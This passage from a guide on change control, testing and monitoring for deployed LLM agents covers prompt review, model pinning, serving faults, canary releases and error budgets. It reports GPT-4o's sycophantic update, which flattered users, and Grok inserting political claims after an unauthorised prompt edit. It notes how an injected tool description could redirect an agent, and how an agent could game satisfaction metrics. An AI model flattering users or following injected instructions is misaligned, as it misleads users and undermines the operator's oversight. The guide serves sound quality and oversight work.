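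#### Which failures were peculiar to models

The deletion bug was an ordinary programming error in which the code repeatedly did something it was supposed to do once. A test with a scripted model could have caught it by moving the clock forward an hour, sending two more messages and checking that the second request still contained the reasoning from the first. The model made the bug harder to notice because the agent kept producing plausible work instead of crashing.

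Anthropic misjudged what users wanted when it changed the reasoning effort. More accuracy tests would not have revealed the mistake, because Anthropic already knew that accuracy would fall slightly.

Only the length limit fits the CACE principle closely. It was a clear instruction about message length, but it harmed code quality. Anthropic says it did so in combination with other prompt changes, so a reviewer would have needed to predict how several instructions would interact.

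#### The new controls

When Claude Code's system prompt changes, Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model, and it continues to test the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Instructions meant for one model should reach only that model. If a change might trade quality for something else, Anthropic will run a wider set of tests, keep the change in limited use for a period and release it gradually.

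More of Anthropic's staff will use exactly the same version as the public. The company is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. When the reviewer had the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

These measures address most of what went wrong, but users still depend on Anthropic to tell them about changes. InfoQ quotes one commenter who objected that the company had published test results obtained with one system prompt and then changed the prompt without notice. A published version number that changed with every prompt edit would at least have let users link their complaints to a release.

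### An edit that skipped review

Review does not help if people can bypass it. On May 14, 2025, for example, someone changed the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It called the edit unauthorised and said that the person who made it had circumvented its code review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources that February.

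By xAI's own account, this was a failure of access control. The same thing could happen to an online shop's price list if one employee could overwrite it alone. The conventional remedy is to have the live system load only prompts that a second person has approved, and to give no individual the password to override that rule. The harness can enforce this by comparing the prompt's hash with the approved one and stopping at startup if they differ.

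Publishing prompts is a weaker protection. Outsiders can spot a crude political instruction, provided that the published text is the one in use, but they can't predict the effect of a subtle one. Newsday reported that the prompts xAI published included the sentence "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." Only tests would show how that sentence changes Grok's answers on vaccines or elections.

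### Matching the checks to the risk

Teams usually sort changes by risk, because testing every change as thoroughly as a new model would slow development and encourage people to look for ways around the process. Whether a change affects what the model receives or what the agent can do is a better guide to risk than the length of the diff, since changing one sentence can do more harm than changing a thousand lines of code.

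| Category | Example | Required before release |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives the same input as before | A faster database query | Code review and ordinary tests |
| The model's input or settings change | A new sentence in the prompt, a reworded tool description, a lower reasoning effort | All of the above, plus the full evaluation suite, with results for each kind of claim and a review of the claims it breaks |
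| The agent's powers or its model change | A refund limit of $200 instead of $100, a new tool, a new model | All of the above, plus tests of forbidden actions, approval by the person responsible for refunds, and a gradual release |
| Return to a version that has already passed | Removing yesterday's prompt edit | One person's decision, with a review afterwards |

The last row matters because a slow approval process does the most harm in an emergency. That row applies only if the shop restores the whole version, including the notes in the agent's memory.

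Somebody also has to put each change in the right category. Anthropic's deletion feature looked like an efficiency measure, which might have placed it in the first row, but it removed text from the model's input. The shop can catch this kind of mistake automatically by running scripted conversations through the old and new harness and comparing the complete requests to the model. If anything differs, the change moves to the second category. The scripts need to cover unusual situations, such as a customer who returns after an hour.

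*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when an agent's model changes, the agent should stop work until it passes validation again, with no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk tiers. Companies will be tempted to grant exceptions when a deadline is close.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with software that learns from data. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to an approved device. A manufacturer that regularly retrains its model to improve it could therefore have to submit a new application for every update.

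The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them, and the agency reviews this plan together with the original device. Changes that follow the plan then need no further application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance and updates a December 2024 version.

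A plan has three parts. The first lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. The second sets out the data and tests for each change and the results it must achieve. The third assesses the risks of the changes, separately and together. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to commit to recording any change that fails its tests and not releasing it, unless the failure turns out to have an unrelated cause. Departing from a plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

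FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a public briefing, gives the example of a system that highlights possible cancers during imaging. Its plan lets the manufacturer speed up detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight into use, but a version for a different dose of the imaging drug needs a new application because the plan does not mention doses.

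#### A plan in use

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, report on an update made under such a plan. Their product, Fibresolve, helps doctors identify a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if the lung measurement is missing.

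The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required them to show that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse, a margin set in advance. The old version found 34 of the 83 cases and the new one found 37, a gain of 3.6 points with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +9.1. The whole interval lies above −10, so the update passed. It also passed on patients without the disease, where the share given a healthy result rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

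The interval includes zero, so the result does not show that the new version is better. The margin was also wide for a product that finds only 41% of cases. With enough patients, a version that found 32% could have passed.

#### What the shop can borrow

This kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, blocks a change until there is evidence that any harm is small. An ordinary regression test blocks a change only if there is evidence of harm, so a small test tends to let changes through. Suppose the shop runs each version on 181 separate claims and both succeed on 93%. A regression test would let the change through. But if the shop's limit is a fall of three points, it needs more runs to rule out a larger one, because the 95% interval for the difference is about −5.3 to +5.3 points.

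The shop's plan might let the prompt team reword instructions and update product information without further approval, provided each new version passed certain tests. It would have to stay within three points of the old version overall and within an agreed margin on every kind of claim, and make no forbidden payments. The plan would not cover adding a new tool or raising the refund limit.

The FDA guidance also calls for comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. If updates were compared only with the previous version, five updates that each lose two points could all pass, and the agent would end up ten points worse than the one the shop first approved.

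The precedent has limits. Fibresolve gives a yes or no answer, and surgical samples supported the correct diagnosis for 95% of the patients in its test. But a refund agent takes many kinds of action, and people can disagree about which were right. The FDA is also independent of the companies whose plans it approves, so the shop should at least have someone outside the prompt team set the margins. These plans are also not yet routine in medicine. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 machine learning-enabled devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 had a plan.

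An agent's memory fits the model least well. FDA guidance allows for devices that update themselves, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. But Healthcare Dive reported that, as of November 2024, the agency had not authorised any AI device that adapts continuously. An agent that writes its own notes about how to handle claims also adapts continuously, unless the organisation holds back each note until it has passed the same tests as a prompt change.

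## Changes made by model providers and other suppliers

A company's review process covers only the changes its own staff make. The shop's refund agent relies on a model, and perhaps on tools, that other companies run and can change without asking the shop.

### Pinned libraries and hosted models

Conventional programs use outside code too. Suppose the shop's payment program uses a supplier's library to convert currencies. A developer pins the library by writing an exact version number, such as 4.2.1, in a file stored with the code. When the supplier releases version 4.3.0, the shop's program keeps using 4.2.1. To upgrade, a developer edits the number, and the edit goes through the usual tests and review. Changing the number back undoes the upgrade. This works because the shop runs its own copy of the library.

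The shop has no copy of a hosted model. Its harness sends text to the provider's API, the interface through which programs make requests, and specifies which model to use. The provider can change the system behind the API while the address and the model's name stay the same. It could replace the model's weights, the numbers from training that determine how the model scores each token. It could also change its safety rules, for example by adding a classifier that screens requests, or the serving system, which includes the router that assigns requests to servers and the code that samples tokens.

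In September 2025, OpenAI began switching emotionally sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a more cautious model under new safety rules. According to Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025), subscribers complained that the company was doing this without their consent.

### Fixed names, moving names and retirement

How much a software team can pin depends on the provider's naming rules. Anthropic guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID never change, but the guarantee does not cover the router, safety classifiers or sampling code. Anthropic tells developers that if a stable model starts behaving differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

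An alias is a name that the provider points at different versions over time. Google Cloud moves its auto-updated aliases to each new stable model. For example, gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, according to a copy of Google's changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026).

Developers can't always recognise an alias from its name. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for a dated version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new version within a week of its release, and advised developers to use specific versions in production.

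OpenAI has also said that it keeps API models fixed. Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders, a research manager there, as saying that the company would give any changed model a new name, except for chatgpt-4o-latest. In February 2026, however, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing the model's name. Developers had to read the release notes to learn of the change.

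Even a fixed version lasts only until the provider retires it. After that, requests to it fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's deprecation page give these recent dates:

| Model | Announcement | Shutdown | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-5.1 | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 6 months |
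| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 2 months |

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. OpenAI does not explain on its page why it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

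Anthropic now gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The terms in its 2024 *Model Deprecations* gave most customers six months' notice and guaranteed that each new model would be available for at least a year. The company still lists retirement dates at least a year after launch for its newest models, but calls them tentative.

Switching from a dated version to its alias does not avoid a retirement. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked if the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated version shut down. OpenAI's page now lists the same shutdown date for both.

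A company that sits between a business and its model provider can also make changes. In *OpenAI Model Swithching*, a support thread for the voice-agent platform Vapi, a customer found that the platform was using a different model from the one they had chosen. The reply explained that Vapi switches models during a call if the first one lacks a required feature or responds too slowly. The faulty changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 also affected Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, although the model API was working normally. Companies that used the SDK were therefore exposed to the changes even if they had pinned their model.

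Some changes cause an obvious error. Anthropic's API version of October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, so a developer whose code sets one will notice as soon as they adopt that version. A change is much harder to notice when the model still answers but behaves differently.

### What changes between versions

Many users already suspected silent changes in 2023, when they thought ChatGPT was getting worse. OpenAI responded that the models in the API were "static" (quoted in Willison, 2023). That summer, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published a study comparing how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved in March and in June. Its best-known result was that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as supplied fell from 52% to 10%.

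Researchers still disagree about what the study shows. Chishti and colleagues write that the fall happened "without any version change", but *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as a comparison of two releases. If so, the study shows what can happen when a model name moves to a new version, but does not test whether a fixed version drifts.

Critics also objected that the June version tended to wrap its code in formatting marks, which stopped the output from running even when the code itself was correct. The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. But a change in format can be just as disruptive for a deployer, because a harness that ran the model's output directly would have failed whether the code was wrong or only wrapped in formatting marks.

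*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of model updates more carefully than earlier work. The researchers drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). Each prompt stated only 10 of the requirements for its task. The researchers then checked how often the output met each requirement, stated or not, across three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3.

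Performance got worse in 22.9% of cases when the model changed. When the prompt left out a requirement, performance fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim.

The 22.9% includes small declines, and with only 200 examples per task, a fall of a point or two could easily be chance. The figure for large falls is more informative. These falls plausibly happen because developers don't write down requirements that the model already meets. The behaviour then depends entirely on the model's defaults, which the next version may not share. Models often meet requirements without being told, and in 41.1% of cases they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

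The shop's agent might always tell customers how long a refund will take, even though its prompt doesn't require it. If a new model stops doing this, customers will write in to ask where their money is. The shop can test for this habit without adding it to the prompt. Adding every such habit isn't a good solution, because Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could fall by 19% as prompts contained more requirements.

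### Serving faults in 2025

Pinning a model version does not protect against faults in how the provider serves it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although the model version had not changed.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs | August 5 | Worse answers to some Claude Sonnet 4 requests | September 4 |
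| A configuration error on some servers | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| A compiler bug in the token-selection code | August 25–26 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration | September 4 and 12 |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests from the same user tended to go there too.

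The third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for an error that sometimes discarded the top-scoring token at temperature 0. Engineers removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. That bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

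Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company also acknowledged relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), lists it as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

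A deployer would have had even less chance of finding the routing fault. Suppose reaching the wrong server made the refund agent 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. With 0.8% of conversations going there, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 points, which no affordable test would detect. Even with 16% going there, the rate would fall by only 3.2 points. If the agent normally succeeded 93% of the time, the deployer would need about 1,300 runs before the fault and 1,300 during it to detect that drop reliably. And because requests tended to stay with one type of server, all the shop's test runs might have gone to healthy servers.

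Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. The provider is better placed to do this because it can test each type of server separately.

### A gate before adoption

When a provider announces a new model version, a team can test it before switching, as it would a new release of a library. Chishti and colleagues propose a three-part procedure. The team first writes down how the model must behave, with a measurable threshold for each requirement. It then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, so that a gain in one group cannot hide a loss in another. Finally, a gate compares each group's results with its threshold and sends the update for review if any group falls short. The team can then rewrite the prompt, change the workflow or stay on the old model while it investigates.

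For the refund agent, the requirements might look like this:

| Test group | Requirement | Threshold for adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | Correct decision and amount | At most 3 points below the current model |
| Claims to refuse | No forbidden payment | None in 300 runs |
| Tool calls | All arguments present and valid | At least 99% |
| Unstated habits | The customer learns when the money will arrive | At least 95% |

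Chishti and colleagues tested the procedure on seven Claude models. They wrote 25 programming prompts on authentication, data checking and structured output, entered them by hand in Claude's web interface, and ran each one three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable, but tasks that required JSON, a common data format, failed in more varied ways. One model returned JavaScript instead of the requested Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data.

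This shows that a small team can carry out the procedure and that grouping the tests can reveal problems an overall score would hide. It does not show that the gate prevents failures in production, and it cannot establish how often each problem occurs. If a model breaks a security rule in none of five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%.

The same problem affects the study's one possible case of a silent change. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which the researchers thought suggested a change in infrastructure. But if the model gets the function right 80% of the time and nothing changes, five runs a day would still produce a perfect first day followed by at least one failure on the second about 22% of the time (0.8⁵ × (1 − 0.8⁵)). The web interface also shows no fixed version identifier,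 so the researchers could not confirm which version they were testing.

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe how such a gate worked at their company, Tursio, which sells software that answers business questions from a customer's databases. Tursio built its product on GPT-4-32k, and its prompts passed every test. OpenAI then gave a year's notice that it would retire the model. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, and then to GPT-4.1 after OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5-preview too.

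Tursio's old prompts passed 97.3% of tests on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. For example, it did not sort the results when a question mentioned "the last three months". After Tursio's engineers rewrote the prompts with more explicit rules and examples, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

That perfect score probably overstates how well the new prompts work, because the engineers revised them to fix failures on the tests. Tursio therefore built a new set of 110 questions from customers' real use, for future migrations. It will need them if it still uses GPT-4.1, which OpenAI plans to shut down in January 2027. The shop should also keep its tests in its own files. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, which developers used to test their models, to close on November 30, 2026, and directed them to another product.

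### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A change-control gate works only when the organization knows an update is coming. To find unannounced changes, the organization can send the model the same requests at regular intervals and compare the answers with earlier ones.

Dima and colleagues do this by measuring simple features of the text, such as the number of words, the range of vocabulary and how positive the tone is. The answers vary from run to run, so they compare whole distributions using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For a feature such as word count, let *F*₁(*x*) be the share of old answers with at most *x* words, and *F*₂(*x*) the share of new ones. The test looks for the largest gap between the two:

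*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

With *n* answers in each batch, a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/*n*) would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If the shop collects 500 answers a month, the limit is 0.086. If 40% of last month's answers had 60 words or fewer and 52% of this month's do, the gap is at least 0.12, which suggests something has changed.

In the study, five older OpenAI models wrote fictional reviews, news stories and social media posts. Word count was one of the best features for telling the models apart. Dima and colleagues also mixed the output of two models to find the smallest change the test could detect. With 11,000 texts in each batch, the test using word count detected a difference of three percentage points in the newer model's share of the texts 97% of the time. With 22,000 texts, it detected a two-point difference 84% of the time, but never a one-point difference.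 The method would therefore probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault in its early weeks, when the fault affected 0.8% of requests.

The models in the study are now obsolete, and successive versions of a current model may write more alike than those did. A daily test with a 5% false-positive rate would also raise about 18 false alarms a year, so the shop should set a stricter limit or repeat the test before acting on an alarm.

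Comparing an agent's actions is usually more useful than comparing its style. The shop could run 50 fixed claims a day and record the refund decisions, amounts and tool calls, which would cost $1.50 a day at 3 cents a run. The rest of the agent, including its memory, must stay the same, or the comparison will also pick up the shop's own edits. Fifty runs would reveal a jump in refusals from 5% to 30%, but not a small decline.

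An alarm doesn't prove that the agent has got worse. As Chishti and colleagues point out, the deployer usually can't tell whether the cause was new weights, new safety rules, the serving system or chance. But the deployer can rerun its full evaluation suite and decide whether the agent is still acceptable.

### Tools that change after approval

Outside tools create a similar problem. Suppose the refund agent uses a courier's tracking tool, and at the start of each run the harness downloads the tool's description from the courier and adds it to the prompt. If the courier adds the sentence "Always offer a replacement for late parcels" to the description, it has in effect edited the agent's instructions without the shop's review. An attacker who gained control of the courier's system could add a more harmful instruction.

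The shop can prevent this by saving the description and list of arguments it approved and sending the model only the saved copy. The harness can compare the courier's current description with the saved one and alert a developer if they differ.

Renaming a tool can also break controls built around it. Google replaced the list_files tool with list_dir in a later version of its hosted Antigravity agent. It also added two tools for searching files, which the agent had previously done with shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Google published the changes and set October 5, 2026 as the shutdown date for the old version. A company with a rule to block or record calls to list_files would have needed to update it, because the old name would no longer match anything. Blocking every tool that isn't on an approved list is safer, since a new or renamed tool then stays blocked until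 someone reviews it.

A saved description doesn't reveal a change in what the tool does. If the courier starts marking parcels as delivered when they reach a local depot, the tool's name, description and arguments all stay the same, but the agent may refuse refunds to customers who are still waiting for their parcels. To catch this, the shop can regularly look up a few parcels whose real status it knows. It can also have the harness reject impossible results, such as a delivery date before the order date.

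### When to leave an old version

Pinning a model version gives the shop time to test, but a shop that kept Claude Opus 4.6 to avoid regressions would have missed Claude Opus 5's large gain on business tasks. Moving to each new release automatically would also be a mistake, because some newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, did worse on those tasks than older ones.

Pinning a model also preserves its known security weaknesses, such as a vulnerability to messages that impersonate the shop's staff, just as a pinned library keeps its known flaws until someone upgrades it. A provider can reduce some of these risks by improving the classifiers around the model, which is one reason a deployer may not want the whole service frozen. But a stricter classifier may also block harmless requests.

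A company can avoid most of these outside changes by downloading a model with open weights and running it on its own servers, where it can keep the weights and serving software fixed for as long as it likes. However, it then has to find faults like the ones Anthropic had in 2025 and install security updates itself. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date, but this only postpones the move to another model.

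For most teams, the best policy is probably to pin a fixed model version, test each promising successor soon after its release and switch when one passes. A team that waits for a retirement notice could have as little as 60 days to rewrite prompts, repeat the tests and release the new version gradually. Teams should also keep a second model, preferably from another provider, that has already passed their tests, so that they can switch to it if their usual model suddenly gets worse and the provider has no older version to offer.

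## Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A refund agent can pass every test and still fail with real customers. Google's *Canarying Releases*, written for conventional services, explains that test environments never match production exactly and that tests don't cover every situation. Engineers therefore release a new version in stages and keep the old one ready so they can roll back. With an agent, each stage needs extra preparation, and rolling back is only a partial remedy because it doesn't recover money the new version has paid out.

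### Shadow running

In shadow running, the old version serves the customer while the new version receives a copy of the messages. The new version can look up orders, but when it requests a refund, the harness records the request without carrying it out. Staff then compare the two versions' decisions. At 3 cents a run, shadowing 2,000 conversations a day costs $60 a day.

Shadow running can find faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment with upgrades to embodied agents, which control robots and other machines. In each repetition, shadow running revealed an average of 17 departures from policy that isolated tests had missed. It also revealed 8 cases of unstable retrying, which the isolated tests never caught because the fault depended on live timing.

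The harness has to block every tool that changes anything. Google warns that artificial traffic sent to a billing system could charge real customers' cards. The two versions can also interfere with each other. If the old version refunds the kettle first, the new version may see the refund when it looks up the order and correctly decline to pay again, which the comparison would count as a disagreement. The harness can avoid this by giving the new version the same lookup results that the old one received.

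A shadowed agent never sees the consequences of its own actions. If it requests a refund to an expired card, the payment system never receives the request, so nobody learns how the agent would have responded to a rejection. This gap is serious because Li and colleagues found that nearly all the failed runs of the leading models they tested came from failure to recover after a rejected action or failed lookup. The customer's next message is also a reply to the old version. Shadow running can therefore check the new version's next step at each point in a conversation, but not how the conversation would have ended.

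### Canary releases

In a canary release, a small share of customers gets the new version for a limited time, and everyone else stays on the old one. The new version's actions, such as refunds, take effect, including any mistaken ones. For agents that modify records, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that shadow running or human approval may be more appropriate than live execution. It also says that any canary needs a stopping condition and someone with the authority to stop it.

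The shop should assign versions by customer rather than by message, so that one version handles the whole conversation and any follow-up. The new version also needs its own memory. Otherwise it could save a bad note that the old version then reads, and both would get worse.

Results must be separated by version, because a faulty release is easy to overlook in the overall figures. In Google's example, a release fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%. Google also advises against comparing the new version's results with the old version's from the week before, because customers behave differently at different times. It recommends running one canary at a time. Overlapping changes were one reason Anthropic struggled to interpret the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026.

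#### How long a canary takes

Suppose the shop has grown to 20,000 conversations a day, and the old version makes a wrong refund in 0.5% of them. A new version raises this to 1%. The shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the increase. It knows the old rate, *p*₀, accurately because most customers are still on the old version. With *p*₁ as the new rate, the number of conversations it needs is

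*n* = (*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

With *z*₁ = 1.645 and *z*₂ = 1.282, this gives (0.116 + 0.128)² / 0.005², or about 2,400 conversations. In that many, the old version would make about 12 wrong refunds and the new one about 24. The shop could set its limit at 19.

| Share on the new version | Conversations a day | Time to reach 2,400 | Conversations in two hours |
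|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 12 days | 17 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2.4 days | 83 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1.2 days | 167 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 3 hours | 1,667 |

A smaller canary delays detection of a subtle fault like this one without reducing the number of customers harmed. The shop needs 2,400 conversations to detect the fault at any share of traffic, and they will include about 12 extra wrong refunds. A small share does protect customers from obvious faults. If the new version refuses every claim and staff need two hours to notice and react, it will have handled 17 conversations at 1% of traffic and 1,667 at full release.

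This is a good reason to use both sizes. The shop might spend a day at 1% to catch gross failures and then move to 10% to look for subtle ones. Google likewise recommends starting with a small group and the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, before moving to a larger group. A slow release also delays any improvement. If the new version halved the rate of wrong refunds, each day at 1% instead of full release would mean about 50 avoidable mistakes.

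Commey suggests giving a new prompt 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. For this shop, that could mean 1,000 to 4,000 conversations. A canary of 1,000 conversations would catch the doubling only about half the time, so it is better to set a canary's length in conversations than in hours. A shop with 50,000 conversations a year would need more than two weeks of its entire traffic for a long enough canary, so it has to rely more on tests before release and on people checking refunds.

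The calculation also assumes that the shop recognises every wrong refund. Suppose it relies on a model judge that catches 40% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good conversations. The share of conversations flagged would rise only from 2.19% to 2.38%, and detecting that increase would take about 53,000 conversations, or nearly nine months at 1% of traffic. Having people check all 2,400 conversations is much quicker. Some mistakes also take time to surface. If customers typically complain about a wrong refusal within a week, a one-day canary will miss most of the complaints.

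### A/B tests

An A/B test splits customers in the same way, but usually uses larger groups and measures such as customer satisfaction to find out which version is better. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank does this. Its card-delivery agent answers customers who are waiting for a new card, and it can order a replacement. Nubank started each variant at 1% of traffic and watched satisfaction, errors, transfers to staff and the self-service rate (the share of requests resolved without staff).

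The satisfaction score was 37 percentage points higher and the self-service rate 29 points higher than with the first version, which could only search help articles and transfer customers to staff. Variants that failed fewer offline tests also tended to score better with customers, which suggests that the tests measured something useful. However, this pattern comes from only 11 versions of one agent, and Nubank had used the tests to screen out unpromising variants.

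Gupta and colleagues point out that a team can raise its agent's satisfaction score by passing difficult or frustrated customers to staff. The refund agent could please customers even more easily by paying every claim. An A/B test that measured only satisfaction would favour a version that did this.

### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released a harmful update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, partly because of favorable A/B test results. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

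OpenAI published a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. It released the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later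 called "the wrong call".

The A/B test could not provide an independent check because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train the update. If users reward flattery, the model learns to flatter them, and their approval then counts as an improvement in the test.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A prompt edit can serve as a quick stopgap during a slower rollback, though the edit is itself untested.

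Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some releases. It had released this update without notice, and it committed to announcing even subtle updates in future.

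The shop should decide before a canary starts who can block the release on judgement alone. If three experienced support staff think the new version pays out too readily, someone should read more of its conversations before the release goes further.

### What teams monitor in production

Monitoring continues after full release, because customers and suppliers keep changing. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) treats live traffic as the final benchmark, since no recorded set of requests fully matches it.

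*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of others, conducted between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the interviewed teams had no fixed benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Among 31 survey respondents, 74% had people check the agent's output, 52% used a model as judge and 42% used rules. The interviewed teams that used a model as judge always combined it with human review. Some sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. The sample is small and probably leans towards the researchers' own contacts.

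Accounts from 2026 describe more automation. AAIF's *Datadog’s 5 Tips for Building AI Agents* reports that Datadog, a monitoring company with about 100 agents in production, tests agents before launch, evaluates them in live use and updates its evaluations as the agents' behaviour drifts. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research, describes a customer-management system in which alerts can automatically suspend an agent. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), commercial monitoring products record traces, token costs, response times, graded quality and user feedback, but may show that usage is falling without showing why.

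Conventional monitoring would miss most wrong refunds because the payment system reports each one as a success. The shop should also track the number and average size of refunds, the share of claims refused, how often customers are transferred to staff, and how many customers write in again within a week. A sudden change in any of these wouldn't prove that a decision was wrong, but it would be a reason to investigate.

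#### Error budgets

A service-level objective is a target for how well a service should perform over a given period. The shop might aim for at least 99.4% of conversations in a month to be free of wrong refunds. The error budget is the number of failures that this target allows. *The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the usual formula to an agent's decisions:

error budget = (1 − objective) × number of decisions

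With 600,000 conversations a month, the budget is 3,600 wrong refunds. The old version makes about 3,000, which leaves 600 for new releases. If the shop gave everyone the version with a 1% error rate, the extra 100 mistakes a day would use up those 600 in six days. In a canary release to 1% of conversations, the same version would add one mistake a day. A team that exhausts its budget normally stops releasing new features and works on reliability.

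*The CASE Framework* proposes linking the agent's freedom to the remaining budget as well. The shop could lower the refund limit from $100 to $50 as the budget runs down, and raise it again when results improve. This gives the shop an option between carrying on as usual and switching the agent off.

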